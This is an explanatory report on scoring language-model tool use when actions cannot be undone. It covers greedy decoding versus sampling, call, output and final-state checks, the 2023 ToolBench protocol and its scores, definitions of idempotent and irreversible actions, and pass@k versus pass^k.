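# Scoring language-model tool use when actions cannot be undone: one greedy action, single-step output checks and final-state checks

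## Tool calls, greedy decoding and actions that cannot be undone

A language model is a program that continues text, but developers can connect it to other software so that some of what it writes runs as a command, such as a search, a hotel booking or a change to a spreadsheet. Researchers call this tool use, and they measure how well models do it using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known right answers. Benchmark designers must decide how many tries each model gets. The number matters little for ordinary text, because a user can throw away a bad paragraph and ask for another, but a command that deletes a file or sends a payment has its effect the first time. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, gave this as their reason for scoring only the first action each model produced.

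For example, an office assistant built on a language model might have access to a folder with two files, `budget_2025.xlsx` and `budget_2026.xlsx`. If the user types "delete last year's budget" in 2026, the assistant should delete `budget_2025.xlsx`. The two names differ by one character, and the folder has no recycle bin or backup.

### From a request to a tool call

Along with the user's request, the assistant's software sends the model a list of functions. Each entry has a name, a sentence or two on what the function does, and a specification of its arguments (the values it needs in order to run). OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, explains that these descriptions go into the text the model receives, so they take up space like any other words. Suppose the office assistant has two functions: `list_files()`, which returns the names in the folder, and `delete_file(path)`.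 The model then has a stretch of text to continue, and it may continue with

`delete_file(path="budget_2025.xlsx")`

A tool call, or API call, is a function name with arguments, which the model writes and other software executes. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that one program offers to others.) When the model writes a call to delete a file, the file still exists, because the model has only written a string. The developer's application reads the string, finds the matching function, runs it, and sends the result back to the model as text, perhaps just the word "deleted". The model then writes another call or a reply to the user.

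An application can add a safeguard after a model writes a tool call and before the call runs. Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, gives the example of an agent (a model acting through tools) that writes a call to `delete_file` while cleaning up old files. The application shows the user what would be deleted before it runs the call. A benchmark can instead compare the text of the call with a correct one and never run it.

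A single response may contain no tool calls, one or several, and OpenAI advises developers to assume several. For scoring, an action is whatever the model emits at one step, whether that is a single tool call or a batch.

### Next-token probabilities and greedy decoding

Models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose the model has written `delete_file(path="budget_` and the year comes next as a single token. With made-up probabilities, the choice might look like this:

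| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2025` (right file) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 | always |
| `2026` (wrong file) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | never |
| `2024` (no such file) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 | never |

The temperature 1 column shows the model's own probabilities, and sampling means drawing a token at random according to them. In ten runs at temperature 1, an assistant that sampled would delete the right file about six times, delete the wrong one about three times, and name a file that does not exist about once. That last mistake would probably only produce an error message.

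Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$, this squares each probability and rescales, which makes the most probable token more likely. At $T = 2$, it takes square roots and rescales, which shifts probability towards the unlikely tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. This limit is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, with no random draw.

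Some testers set a very low temperature instead. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public ranking of models on tool use, uses 0.001 by default, according to *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), an extension of the leaderboard that looks at what each call does. With the numbers above, that temperature turns a two-to-one preference for the right file into odds of $2^{1000}$ to one, which is effectively greedy decoding, at least in theory.

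Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but doesn't correct the model's errors. If the model had given 0.45 to `2026` and 0.40 to `2025`, sampling would still choose the right file in four runs out of ten, while greedy decoding would delete the wrong one every time.

Greedy decoding also works token by token, so it need not produce the most probable call. If the model gives 0.55 to opening the call with `delete_file` and 0.45 to opening with `list_files`, which takes no arguments, greedy decoding opens with `delete_file` and, on the table's numbers, goes on to the 2025 file. That whole call has probability 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 (treating everything in between as certain), while the more careful call, `list_files()`, had 0.45. A benchmark that scores only the top-1 greedy action, the single action that greedy decoding produces with no second try, would never score `list_files()` here.

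### Feedback between calls

Listing the files first helps only if the model gets the list before it writes the deletion, and benchmarks differ on whether it does. Xu and colleagues define the difference formally. A single-step model writes all its calls from the goal and the function descriptions, before any result comes back. A multi-step model sends one segment of calls to the environment (the software it acts on) and uses the observation it gets back to write the next segment, until it reaches an exit state.

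"Single-step" means that the model gets no feedback between calls, though the name suggests a single call. In a house-hunting task from the same paper, the model has to set a location, say whether the user wants to buy or rent, add criteria such as price and number of bedrooms, and then call a search function. A correct answer can easily take seven calls, and the model writes them all without seeing any results.

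The office assistant could be given a task in either format. In a single-step task, it might write `list_files()` and `delete_file(path="budget_2025.xlsx")` together, so it can't use the listing to check the file name. If the file is really named `budget-2025.xlsx`, with a hyphen, the deletion fails and the assistant can't correct it. In a multi-step task, the assistant writes `list_files()`, gets the names, and only then writes the deletion. It also gets the result of the deletion, so it may notice that it has removed the wrong file, but it can't undo the deletion. The full sequence of actions and results in one run is the trajectory.

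### Three ways to mark the answer

Scoring also requires choosing what to compare. For each task, the benchmark's makers usually record a correct call or sequence of calls, called the reference call. The office assistant's reference call is `delete_file(path="budget_2025.xlsx")`.

A call check compares the text or structure of the model's call with the reference call, without executing anything. It catches the wrong year, but if it requires an exact text match, it also rejects `./budget_2025.xlsx`, which is another way of writing the same path.

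An output check executes the model's call and compares its output with the reference call's output. This works for a weather query, but it works poorly for a deletion if the function returns only "deleted", since deleting the wrong file returns the same word.

A final-state check compares the environment at the end of a run, or of a turn (everything the assistant does between one user message and the next), with the state the task requires. Here the folder would have to contain `budget_2026.xlsx` and no longer contain `budget_2025.xlsx`. The steps taken to reach that state don't affect the score. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that under BFCL's version of this check, a model that deletes a file and then recreates it scores the same as one that made only the reference calls.

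BFCL's checks followed this order, from the structure of a call to its execution to the resulting state. None of them fully replaces the others, because each misses something.

### Reading, repeating, undoing and resetting

Writers on risky actions use "safe", "idempotent", "destructive" and "irreversible" in ways that overlap and sometimes conflict. These terms refer to four separate properties, which are easier to distinguish with some notation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the settings in which researchers train and test agents, defines an environment partly by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. Without randomness, the function gives a single next state, and $f(s, a)$ denotes the state that follows when action $a$ happens in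 state $s$.

An action, such as `list_files()`, is read-only if $f(s, a) = s$ for every state $s$. Web programmers call such actions "safe". *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for requests between browsers and web servers, uses the word for requests that are essentially read-only.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once, so that $f(f(s, a), a) = f(s, a)$. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second attempt changes nothing, but adding a row to a table is not, because each repetition adds another row. Idempotence depends only on the state, so the replies can differ. MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference page for web developers, gives the example of a deletion request that returns the code for success the first time and "not found" after that. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) lists GET, which fetches data,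 as both safe and idempotent, DELETE as idempotent but not safe, and POST, which submits data, as neither.

Programmers care about idempotence because connections drop. If no reply arrives, the client can send an idempotent request again without knowing whether the first one got through. But idempotence doesn't protect a user whose assistant deletes the wrong budget, because the first call does all the damage.

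An action $a$ is irreversible in state $s$ if no later actions open to the agent or its user lead from $f(s, a)$ back to $s$. Irreversibility depends on the environment as much as on the function called. Fielding likens the web's DELETE to the Unix command `rm`, in that it removes the link between a name and some content, while the server may or may not destroy the content itself. Deleting `budget_2026.xlsx` is therefore permanent only if the user has no access to a backup.

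Some researchers instead judge irreversibility by whether an action's effects can be compensated for. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on rolling back the work of agents, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if it would cost too much. *POLAR* (2026), a method by Yunju Kang and colleagues for blocking risky tool calls, scores each call by how well it can be undone. An exact inverse scores highest, a compensating action loses credit for whatever it fails to restore, and a conditional undo counts only while its condition holds. Calls that use something up, or whose effects reach outside the system, score zero. A graded scale probably describes cancellations and refunds better than a yes or no, but the strict sense of "irreversible" is enough for the two budget files.

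Sources define "idempotent" and "destructive" differently. *Revisable by Design* uses "idempotent" for actions that do not modify the world at all, which Fielding calls "safe". A deletion therefore cannot be idempotent in that paper's usage, although it always is under the web standard. Model Context Protocol has separate labels for read-only, destructive and idempotent tools, and uses "destructive" to mean the opposite of additive. Kovalenko and Redchych call a tool call destructive if it changes state and either cannot be undone or reaches a third party. Sending an email is destructive by their definition, but it looks additive under the protocol's because it adds a message and removes nothing.

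Their counts show how little the properties overlap. They ran all 128 functions in BFCL's simulated services and compared the state before and after. They found that 79 functions only read and 49 changed something. Of those 49, 16 were non-idempotent. The other 33 were idempotent and included `rm`, so treating idempotent functions as harmless would have allowed file deletion. The runs alone could not show whether a change was destructive, so four annotators (two people and two language models) judged this. The final list of destructive functions had 24 entries, including `rm`.

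The last property belongs to the test and not to the action. A tester can reset an environment if some operation from outside, not available to the agent, puts it back in its starting state. Simulators usually allow this, which is much of their appeal; Li and colleagues give cost, safety and privacy as reasons for not letting models practise on the real world, and add that real environments are impossible to reproduce exactly. A few functions for a slightly better-equipped office assistant show how the four properties combine:

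| Call | Changes anything? | Does repeating it change more? | Can the user undo it? | Can a tester reset a simulator afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | no | no | nothing to undo | yes |
| Rename a file | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Add a row to a budget | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Delete a file, with no backup | yes | no | no | yes |
| Email the budget to a client | yes | yes | no | yes |

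The last column is the same in every row. A deletion that would be permanent in real use can be undone in testing, because the tester can copy the two files back and run the model again as many times as needed.

Conversely, a user may be able to undo an action in an environment that the testers do not reset. In one task from ToolBench, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built, models remove pictures from a list of favourites on a live website. A user who removes the wrong picture can add it again. But the website is not a simulator that can be reset, so if the reference call has already removed the picture, an identical call from the model fails. For those requests, Xu and colleagues compared the text of the calls instead.

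That a file deletion would be permanent in a real office does not by itself limit what a tester can do in a simulator. The tester can let the model try once with greedy decoding, or sample many tries and report how often at least one succeeds (pass@k) or how often all of them do (pass^k). But a user with only one copy of each file needs a score that predicts how the model will act when it has one try.

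## The 2023 ToolBench protocol: one greedy action, marked in two ways

Xu and colleagues at SambaNova, an AI company, wanted to know whether businesses wary of sending data to closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 could do the same work with openly available ones. To compare the two, they built ToolBench, a set of eight tasks with 795 test requests in total. (The ToolLLM paper, from the same year, has a different benchmark with the same name.) The study was not designed to examine irreversible actions. An appendix gives the scoring rule and the reason for it.

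### One action and no second try

Xu and colleagues turn sampling off and score only the top action because, in practice, there is no chance to reset and try again once an action has run. If an office assistant deletes the wrong budget, it gets no credit for a better call it would have generated in another sample.

The rule applies to both single-step and multi-step tasks. If $g$ is the user's goal, $D$ the function descriptions and $M$ the model, the calls $C$ in a single-step task are

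$$C = M(g, D)$$

In a multi-step task, the segment of calls $C_t$ at step $t$ also depends on the earlier segments and the observations $o$:

$$C_t = M(g, D, C_1, o_1, \ldots, C_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The one-action limit is therefore harsher in the single-step format, where the result depends entirely on one uninterrupted piece of text. In the multi-step format, the model gets one greedy action per step, and each action changes the environment for the next one. The model can't restart the run, but it can often repair a mistake by going back a page or moving an object again.

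A benchmark may allow only one attempt for reasons unrelated to irreversible actions. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models on eight interactive environments without repeated trials or search, because that was the easiest, cheapest and most common way to deploy an agent.

### Eight tasks and their scorers

In outline, Xu and colleagues mark single-step tasks by the output of the API calls and multi-step tasks by the final status of the environment. WebShop and Tabletop are the multi-step ones. The scorers for the individual tasks are more varied than the outline suggests:

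| Task | Format | Functions | Test requests | What the scorer looks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWeather | single-step | 9 | 100 | output of the first `curl` line |
| The Cat API | single-step | 6 | 100 | output, or the text of the call for deletions |
| Home Search | single-step | 15 | 100 | whether the calls run, and their overlap with the reference |
| Trip Booking | single-step | 20 | 120 | the same as Home Search |
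| Google Sheets | single-step | 108 | 70 | values and formats in the sheet |
| VirtualHome | single-step | 40 | 100 | whether the program runs, and its overlap with the reference |
| WebShop | multi-step | 2 | 100 | whether the model buys something suitable within 25 steps |
| Tabletop | multi-step | 32 | 105 | positions of the objects |

OpenWeather is the simplest output check. The model has to write a request to a weather service as a command for `curl`, a program that sends web requests. The scorer runs the first such line and requires exactly the output that the reference call returns. If the model writes a wrong request and then a right one, it fails. But it can put the arguments in any order, since the service returns the same weather. Xu and colleagues built software to execute the calls so that models would not have to match the reference call exactly.

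Home Search needs several calls per request, so an answer can be partly right. Besides checking whether the calls run, the scorer computes an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference is in the model's answer):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference sets six search criteria, and the model sets five of them and adds no others. Its precision is 1, its recall is 5/6, and its F1 score is about 0.91. But the headline figure for the task is a success rate, and this search counts as a failure.

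Google Sheets doesn't fit the two-way outline very well. The model gets no feedback, so the task is single-step, but the scorer compares the values and formats in the sheet, which is a final-state check in this report's terms. In one request, the model gets a small table of meats with their costs and prices and must change the price of beef to 10. The right answer is a single line that writes 10 into cell C2.

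VirtualHome, a simulated household, has two scores that can differ widely. Executability is the share of programs that run. The other score uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of steps that occurs in the same order in both the model's program and the reference. If the reference is "walk to the kitchen, open the fridge, take the milk, close the fridge" and the model leaves out opening the fridge, the longest common subsequence has three steps.

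When Xu and colleagues gave the models function descriptions but no examples, 78% of the programs from LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, ran, against 40.8% of GPT-4's. On overlap with the reference, LLaMA-30B scored 0.3 and GPT-4 scored 8.0. The order of the two models reverses although the programs are the same. LLaMA-30B was writing household programs that ran and had almost nothing to do with the request. (Neither score is impressive, but that is a separate problem.)

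### Why deletions in The Cat API needed another check

Xu and colleagues could not mark deletions by output on one live website, The Cat API, a public web service for pictures of cats. According to the directory API Evangelist, the call to delete a favourite identifies it by its ID and returns either code 200 (success) or code 400 (error).

When the model's call is identical to the reference call, whichever one the scorer runs second returns an error, because the first has already removed the favourite.

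The deletion is idempotent, but an output check compares the replies, which can still differ. Weather requests don't have this problem because they leave the service unchanged, so the scorer can run one after the other.

Xu and colleagues instead used a word-for-word comparison, which brings back the restriction they had built their software to avoid. For example, `curl -X DELETE` and `curl --request DELETE` send the same request, but the comparison accepts only the form that the reference uses. Saving the correct reply in advance would have been no better, because each new run would still have needed a favourite to delete, and a model that removed the wrong picture could have received the same success message.

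The testers could probably have put the picture back between the two calls, with some extra work. The Dog API's *Votes and Favourites* documents a similar service, where users save a favourite by sending the picture's ID but delete it by a separate favourite ID. If the cat service works the same way, saving the picture again would presumably create a new favourite with a new ID, and the reference call would still contain the old one. The testers would then have had to look up the new ID and rewrite the request and the reference every time.

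Whether the deletion is irreversible therefore depends on what counts as the state. A user can get the picture back in the list, but probably not with its old ID. The output check failed because the state had changed and nobody reset it between two calls.

### Buying once in WebShop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the situation that Xu and colleagues give as their reason. It simulates an online shop built from about 1.18 million Amazon products, with shopping instructions written by people. The model acts by searching and clicking. It can page through results, open a product, read the details, and return to the search page any number of times. The model can take back all of these steps until it clicks "Buy", which ends the episode and can't be undone.

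The reward for the purchase lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an instruction lists $n$ attributes and options and sets a price limit, and the product bought matches $m$ of the $n$. The reward is then

$$r = k \cdot \frac{m + p}{n + 1}$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and the factor $k$ lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain and have puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. It has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. If the model buys red sneakers that meet all the other requirements, it earns 3/4.

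Yao and colleagues report the average reward times 100 as the task score, and the share of episodes with a reward of exactly 1 as the success rate. The two measures can differ widely. A simple rule that pastes the instruction into the search box and buys the first result, without choosing any options, had a task score of 45.6 and a success rate of 9.6%. Their human experts had a task score of 82.1 and a success rate of 59.6%.

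ToolBench's WebShop figures are less clear, because they are described in two ways. The appendix describes success as a purchase with positive reward within 25 steps, which the red sneakers would satisfy. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues say that they report rewards for WebShop, and their leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives the same description. Under either description, a score of zero means that the model practically never bought anything that even partly matched the request.

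The step limit affects the score too. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to correct failed agents, also allows 25 steps, because a Llama model ran out of steps in 80% of episodes in a trial with a limit of 15. Continuing to compare products may be sensible when only one purchase is allowed, but a model that runs out of steps doing so gets the same score as one that never understood the task.

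### The scores from 2023

Xu and colleagues ran their largest comparison with three worked examples in each prompt (3-shot). These are some of the results, given as percentages or scores out of 100. Text-davinci-003 was an earlier OpenAI model, and the two StarCoder models are open models for writing code.

| Task | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-30B | StarCoderBase | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
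| OpenWeather | 93.0 | 99.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| The Cat API | 96.0 | 98.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Home Search | 97.0 | 97.0 | 84.0 | 66.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| Trip Booking | 96.7 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 45.0 | 63.3 | 51.7 |
| Google Sheets | 62.9 | 62.9 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 42.9 | 48.0 |
| VirtualHome (overlap) | 23.5 | 25.1 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| WebShop Short | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
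| Tabletop | 81.0 | 66.7 | 30.5 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 21.9 |

WebShop had two versions, Long and Short, with pools of 1,533 and 200 examples to draw on. Nearly every model failed the Long version. GPT-4 and LLaMA-65B both scored 0.0, and StarCoderBase scored highest, at 5.8.

These scores are out of date. GPT-4 dates from early 2023, and agents have since become much better at WebShop. *TSBPO* (2026), a paper on training agents by branching off from their own runs, reports success in 81% of 3,000 episodes. *TAPO* (2026), on another training method, reports 74 to 78% for models with 7 billion parameters, about a ninth of the size of LLaMA-65B. Both papers' figures are success rates, not average rewards, and success is now usually defined strictly. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, counts an episode as a success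 only if the match is perfect. However, *TSBPO* uses a catalogue of 1,000 products, which is presumably easier to search than the original million.

### What GPT-4's zero can show

GPT-4 beat LLaMA-65B by 93 to 90 on OpenWeather, which has an output check, but lost by 0 to 41 on WebShop Short, which has a final-state check. The table doesn't support the conclusion that checking outputs favors one model and checking final states favors the other, or that GPT-4 could write calls but couldn't act on feedback.

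The OpenWeather gap is three requests out of a hundred. If the requests are a random sample of possible weather questions, the standard error of the difference is about four percentage points, so the two models could easily be equally good. The WebShop gap is far too large to be chance, but the task, the prompt, the feedback, the number of actions and the unit of the score all differ between OpenWeather and WebShop. Isolating the effect of the marking would require marking the same runs in both ways, as happens with the two VirtualHome scores and with Yao and colleagues' two measures for WebShop.

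Tabletop is the most useful comparison with WebShop because it is also a multi-step task with a final-state check. GPT-4 won it by 81.0 to 30.5, so the problem in WebShop was not a general effect of final-state checks.

A lack of shopping ability probably doesn't explain GPT-4's 0.0 in ToolBench either. Using *AgentKit* (2024), a framework that splits an agent's reasoning into separate prompts, GPT-4 scored 70.2 on the first 100 WebShop instructions without seeing any examples. Using *AgentLite* (2024), a software library for building agents, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 got an average reward of 0.676 on 251 tasks. These scores aren't strictly comparable with ToolBench's, because both set-ups gave the model more help. Even the rule that buys the first search result scored 45.6 in the original shop, more than LLaMA-65B's 41.2.

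My best reading of the table would have been instruction tuning, since OpenAI's models had it and the original LLaMA models didn't.

The other rows on the leaderboard don't support that. An instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-13B scores 2.7, down from 27.6 for the original, but an instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-34B, a later model for code, scores 26.0, up from 5.5. StarCoder, which is StarCoderBase with further training on Python, scores 0.0, while StarCoderBase scores 23.1. When Xu and colleagues tuned LLaMA-30B on ToolBench-style data, its OpenWeather score rose from 78 to 100, but its WebShop Short score fell from 30.6 to zero.

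Swings like these suggest that WebShop scores depended heavily on whether a model kept to the expected form of action. Liu and colleagues call a failure "invalid format" when an agent ignores the format it was told to use, and "invalid action" when the format is right but the action isn't available. Either would keep a model from reaching the "Buy" button. The scores suggest that GPT-4 failed in this way, but only its transcripts would settle it.

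The zero is still a fair result for GPT-4 with that prompt and one greedy run, because a shopper using exactly that set-up would have ended up with nothing. It is misleading when someone reads it as a fact about the model, or averages it with other scores, as the leaderboard does. GPT-4 averages 68.8 there and LLaMA-65B 55.6. Without WebShop the averages would be 78.6 and 57.6, so this one task shrinks GPT-4's lead from 21 points to 13.

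### Few of the actions are irreversible

Xu and colleagues' reason for allowing one try fits deployed tools better than it fits their test set. Of the five tasks they collected themselves, OpenWeather, Home Search and Trip Booking only look things up. (Trip Booking submits searches for tickets and rooms.) A user who got the wrong forecast could ask again. Google Sheets tasks change data, but a user can usually type the old price back into the cell. The Cat API's deletions come closest to a permanent change in a live service, but a user would lose only a bookmark to a cat picture.

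The other three tasks, which Xu and colleagues adapted from earlier work, take place in simulations. The purchase in WebShop is final within the episode, but no real money is spent and a tester can reopen the shop. A high ToolBench score is mostly evidence that a model can find the right search or edit in one attempt. It provides little evidence about how the model behaves when a mistake would be permanent, because very few of the requests carry that risk.

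Later researchers reused the look-up tasks in particular. *API-BLEND* (2024), a collection of training and test data for tool use, includes Home Search and Trip Booking unchanged. *TOOLVERIFIER* (Mekala, Weston and colleagues, 2024) used those two tasks along with OpenWeather and The Cat API, and scored a call as correct if its response exactly matched the reference call's response.

Their method lets the system reconsider its choices before it executes a single call. The system picks its two most likely tools, writes a question that would distinguish them, answers it, and then chooses. It then does much the same for each argument. With both checks, the average success rate rose from 81.4% to 89.5%. Scoring only the first greedy output of a model on its own can't capture this kind of improvement, although the user's data would be exposed to just one call in either case.

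### Three runs without sampling

In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues ran each job three times with different random seeds and reported the average. A seed fixes the random draws in a program, but greedy decoding makes none, so at first sight the three runs should be identical.

GPT-4's three runs on OpenWeather without examples did not all give the same score. They averaged 81.3% on 100 requests each, which means 244 successes in 300 attempts, and 244 isn't divisible by three. Xu and colleagues call the variation minimal and leave the deviations to an appendix, but they warn that changes in low scores, typically those under 20%, may be mostly fluctuation.

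The 2023 ToolBench paper attributes the variation in scores to the retrieval of examples, the public APIs, and the WebShop and Tabletop environments. None of these requires the model to sample. We can only infer how each one changed a particular score. For example, a weather station might update its reading between the reference call and the model's call, so that two identical requests return different outputs and the model fails.

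WebShop has a more definite source of randomness. *ExpeL* (2023), a paper on agents that learn from their own experience, notes that the original environment draws some product prices, and the price limits in the instructions, at random from a range. *ExpeL* replaced these draws with averages to make its runs repeatable. Without that change, a model could choose the same sneakers in two runs and be within budget in only one.

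## What one greedy action measures and whether irreversibility requires it

The 2023 rule combines two decisions, which are to score a single action and to get that action by greedy decoding. Xu and colleagues gave one reason for both. In steps, their argument runs:

1. In practice, software executes an action once.
2. After the action has run, nobody can reset the environment and try another.
3. A benchmark should therefore score only the top action, with sampling disabled.

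Steps 1 and 2 give a good reason to score one executed action rather than the best of several, but no reason to require greedy decoding. An assistant could instead sample its call at random, write eight calls and compare them before running one, or show the user the file name and wait for approval. In each case, it would still execute only one call, and the deletion would be just as irreversible.

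The conclusion does follow if we add the premise that the deployed system uses greedy decoding and executes whatever it outputs. If that premise is false, the greedy score measures a different system from the one people will use. Without the premise, steps 1 and 2 support a more general rule, that an evaluation should score one executed action per decision, chosen the way the deployed system would choose it.

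Step 2 also has an exception. A programmer can give a model ten copies of some code, let it make one attempt on each, and keep the best, because the original stays unchanged. This requires copies, and Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* that an agent working on a user's own machine has no obvious source of them, since the machine itself is the environment.

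### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds, comes from code generation, where a wrong program costs little. The tester runs it, watches it fail and throws it away. *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark for Python programming, traces the measure to work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019. The usual estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The tester generates $n$ programs for a problem, with $n \geq k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

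$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn without replacement from the $n$ all fail. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, needed a measure for customer service. In their benchmark, a model talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and changes records in a database. An airline can't have eight agents handle the same booking and keep the best result. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ independent tries succeed, with the estimator

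$$\text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and $k$ is 2. Eight runs form 28 pairs. Only one pair has two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/28 = 0.964. Fifteen pairs have two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28 = 0.536. For $k = 1$, both measures equal the success rate, 0.75. As $k$ grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

Putting 0.75 straight into the formulas for independent tries, without the binomials, gives 1 − 0.25² = 0.938 for pass@2 and 0.75² = 0.563 for pass^2. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warns that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. Squaring the observed rate is equivalent to drawing runs with replacement, so a failed run can be paired with itself. For $k = 2$ and a true success rate $p$, the shortcut is too low for pass@2 by $p(1-p)/n$ on average, and too high for pass^2 by the same amount.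 Overestimating pass^2 makes an agent look more reliable than it is, which is the worse error when mistakes are permanent.

Steps 1 and 2 rule out using pass@k to predict how such an agent will perform. A user who loses the only copy of a file on the first try gains nothing from a correct fifth try. Pass^k is still usable. It also requires running the task $k$ times, but those runs can represent $k$ different customers who each get one try. An airline's agent, for example, may handle the same kind of cancellation thousands of times, and each cancellation can be final.

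Researchers do use pass@k for tools, though. In *TopoCurate*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a shift in tool-use evaluation from greedy pass@1 towards pass@k, and use pass@k to gauge how many different solutions an agent can find. That is useful for selecting training data, which is their purpose, but a customer can't learn from it what to expect.

### A right answer with two spellings

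Greedy decoding can fail on a request that the model mostly gets right. Suppose a user again asks the office assistant to delete last year's budget, and `delete_file` accepts wildcards. The model has written `delete_file(path="` and has to continue. With made-up probabilities, the options are:

| Path | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `budget_2025.xlsx` | deletes the right file | 0.30 |
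| `./budget_2025.xlsx` | deletes the right file | 0.25 |
| `*.xlsx` | deletes both budgets | 0.35 |
| anything else | error message | 0.10 |

These options all differ at the first token, and the example treats every later token as certain to keep the arithmetic simple. Greedy decoding picks the asterisk, which has a probability of 0.35, and deletes both budgets. Deleting the right file has a total probability of 0.55, but that is split between two ways of writing the path, and neither is more likely than the asterisk.

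| How the model is used or scored | Actions executed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 |
| One sample | 1 | 0.55 |
| Vote over 100 candidates, grouped by effect | 1 | about 0.98 |
| Pass@5 | 5 | 0.982 |
| Pass^5 | 5 | 0.050 |

The last two rows are 1 − 0.45⁵ and 0.55⁵. For the vote, the assistant samples 100 calls without running any of them, counts how many would have each effect, and runs one call from the largest group. With five calls instead of 100, the vote would be right only a little over two-thirds of the time.

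Voting works here only if the assistant recognises that the two paths name the same file. If it counts identical strings, with enough candidates `*.xlsx` wins 35 to 30 and both budgets are lost. Benchmark designers have the same problem with call checks, which can reject a correct call because of how it is written. An agent that compares its own candidates must solve it before acting.

The vote over 100 candidates and pass@5 have almost the same value, but only the vote is useful to the owner of the budgets, because pass@5 assumes that someone restores the folder after every try. If the user let the assistant keep trying until it got the right file, it would try `*.xlsx` before either correct path 39% of the time (0.35 out of 0.90).

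Pass@5 can legitimately serve as an upper bound here. At least one of five candidates is right 98.2% of the time, so no method of choosing among the five can do better than that. The five-way vote is right about 68% of the time, and a better judge of the same candidates could recover some of the difference.

Real models prefer worse actions fairly often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, looked at points where different runs had continued from the same context with different tools. At 49% of these points, the tool the model ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative. This result doesn't depend on split spellings. If a model prefers the wrong tool, sampling more calls and counting votes will probably favour that tool too, and only a separate judgment of the candidates can help.

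### When greedy decoding hides failures

Greedy scoring can also overstate a model's reliability. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the model gives a probability of 0.90 to the right call and 0.10 to a harmful one on each. The model scores 100% under greedy decoding, but it would fail about ten of the same tasks if it were deployed with sampling at temperature 1. A model that gives 0.999 to the right call every time would get the same benchmark score.

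Sampling makes failure more likely as the task gets longer. If a run needs ten such actions and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a sampled run succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while the greedy run still succeeds every time.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in which Qwen2-7B, a small open model, answered a school mathematics problem correctly with greedy decoding but got it wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Scores on whole benchmarks also differed between greedy decoding and sampling. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-3-8B scored 58.5 with greedy decoding and averaged 31.8 when sampled at temperature 1. GPT-4-Turbo's gap was smaller, at 89.6 against 84.1.

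The choice between greedy decoding and sampling could even change which model scored higher. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding but lost 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling. These models are old, and the gaps between greedy and sampled scores may well be smaller for current ones. None of these tasks involved tools, but a greedy score for a tool-using model can mislead in the same way if its users run it with sampling.

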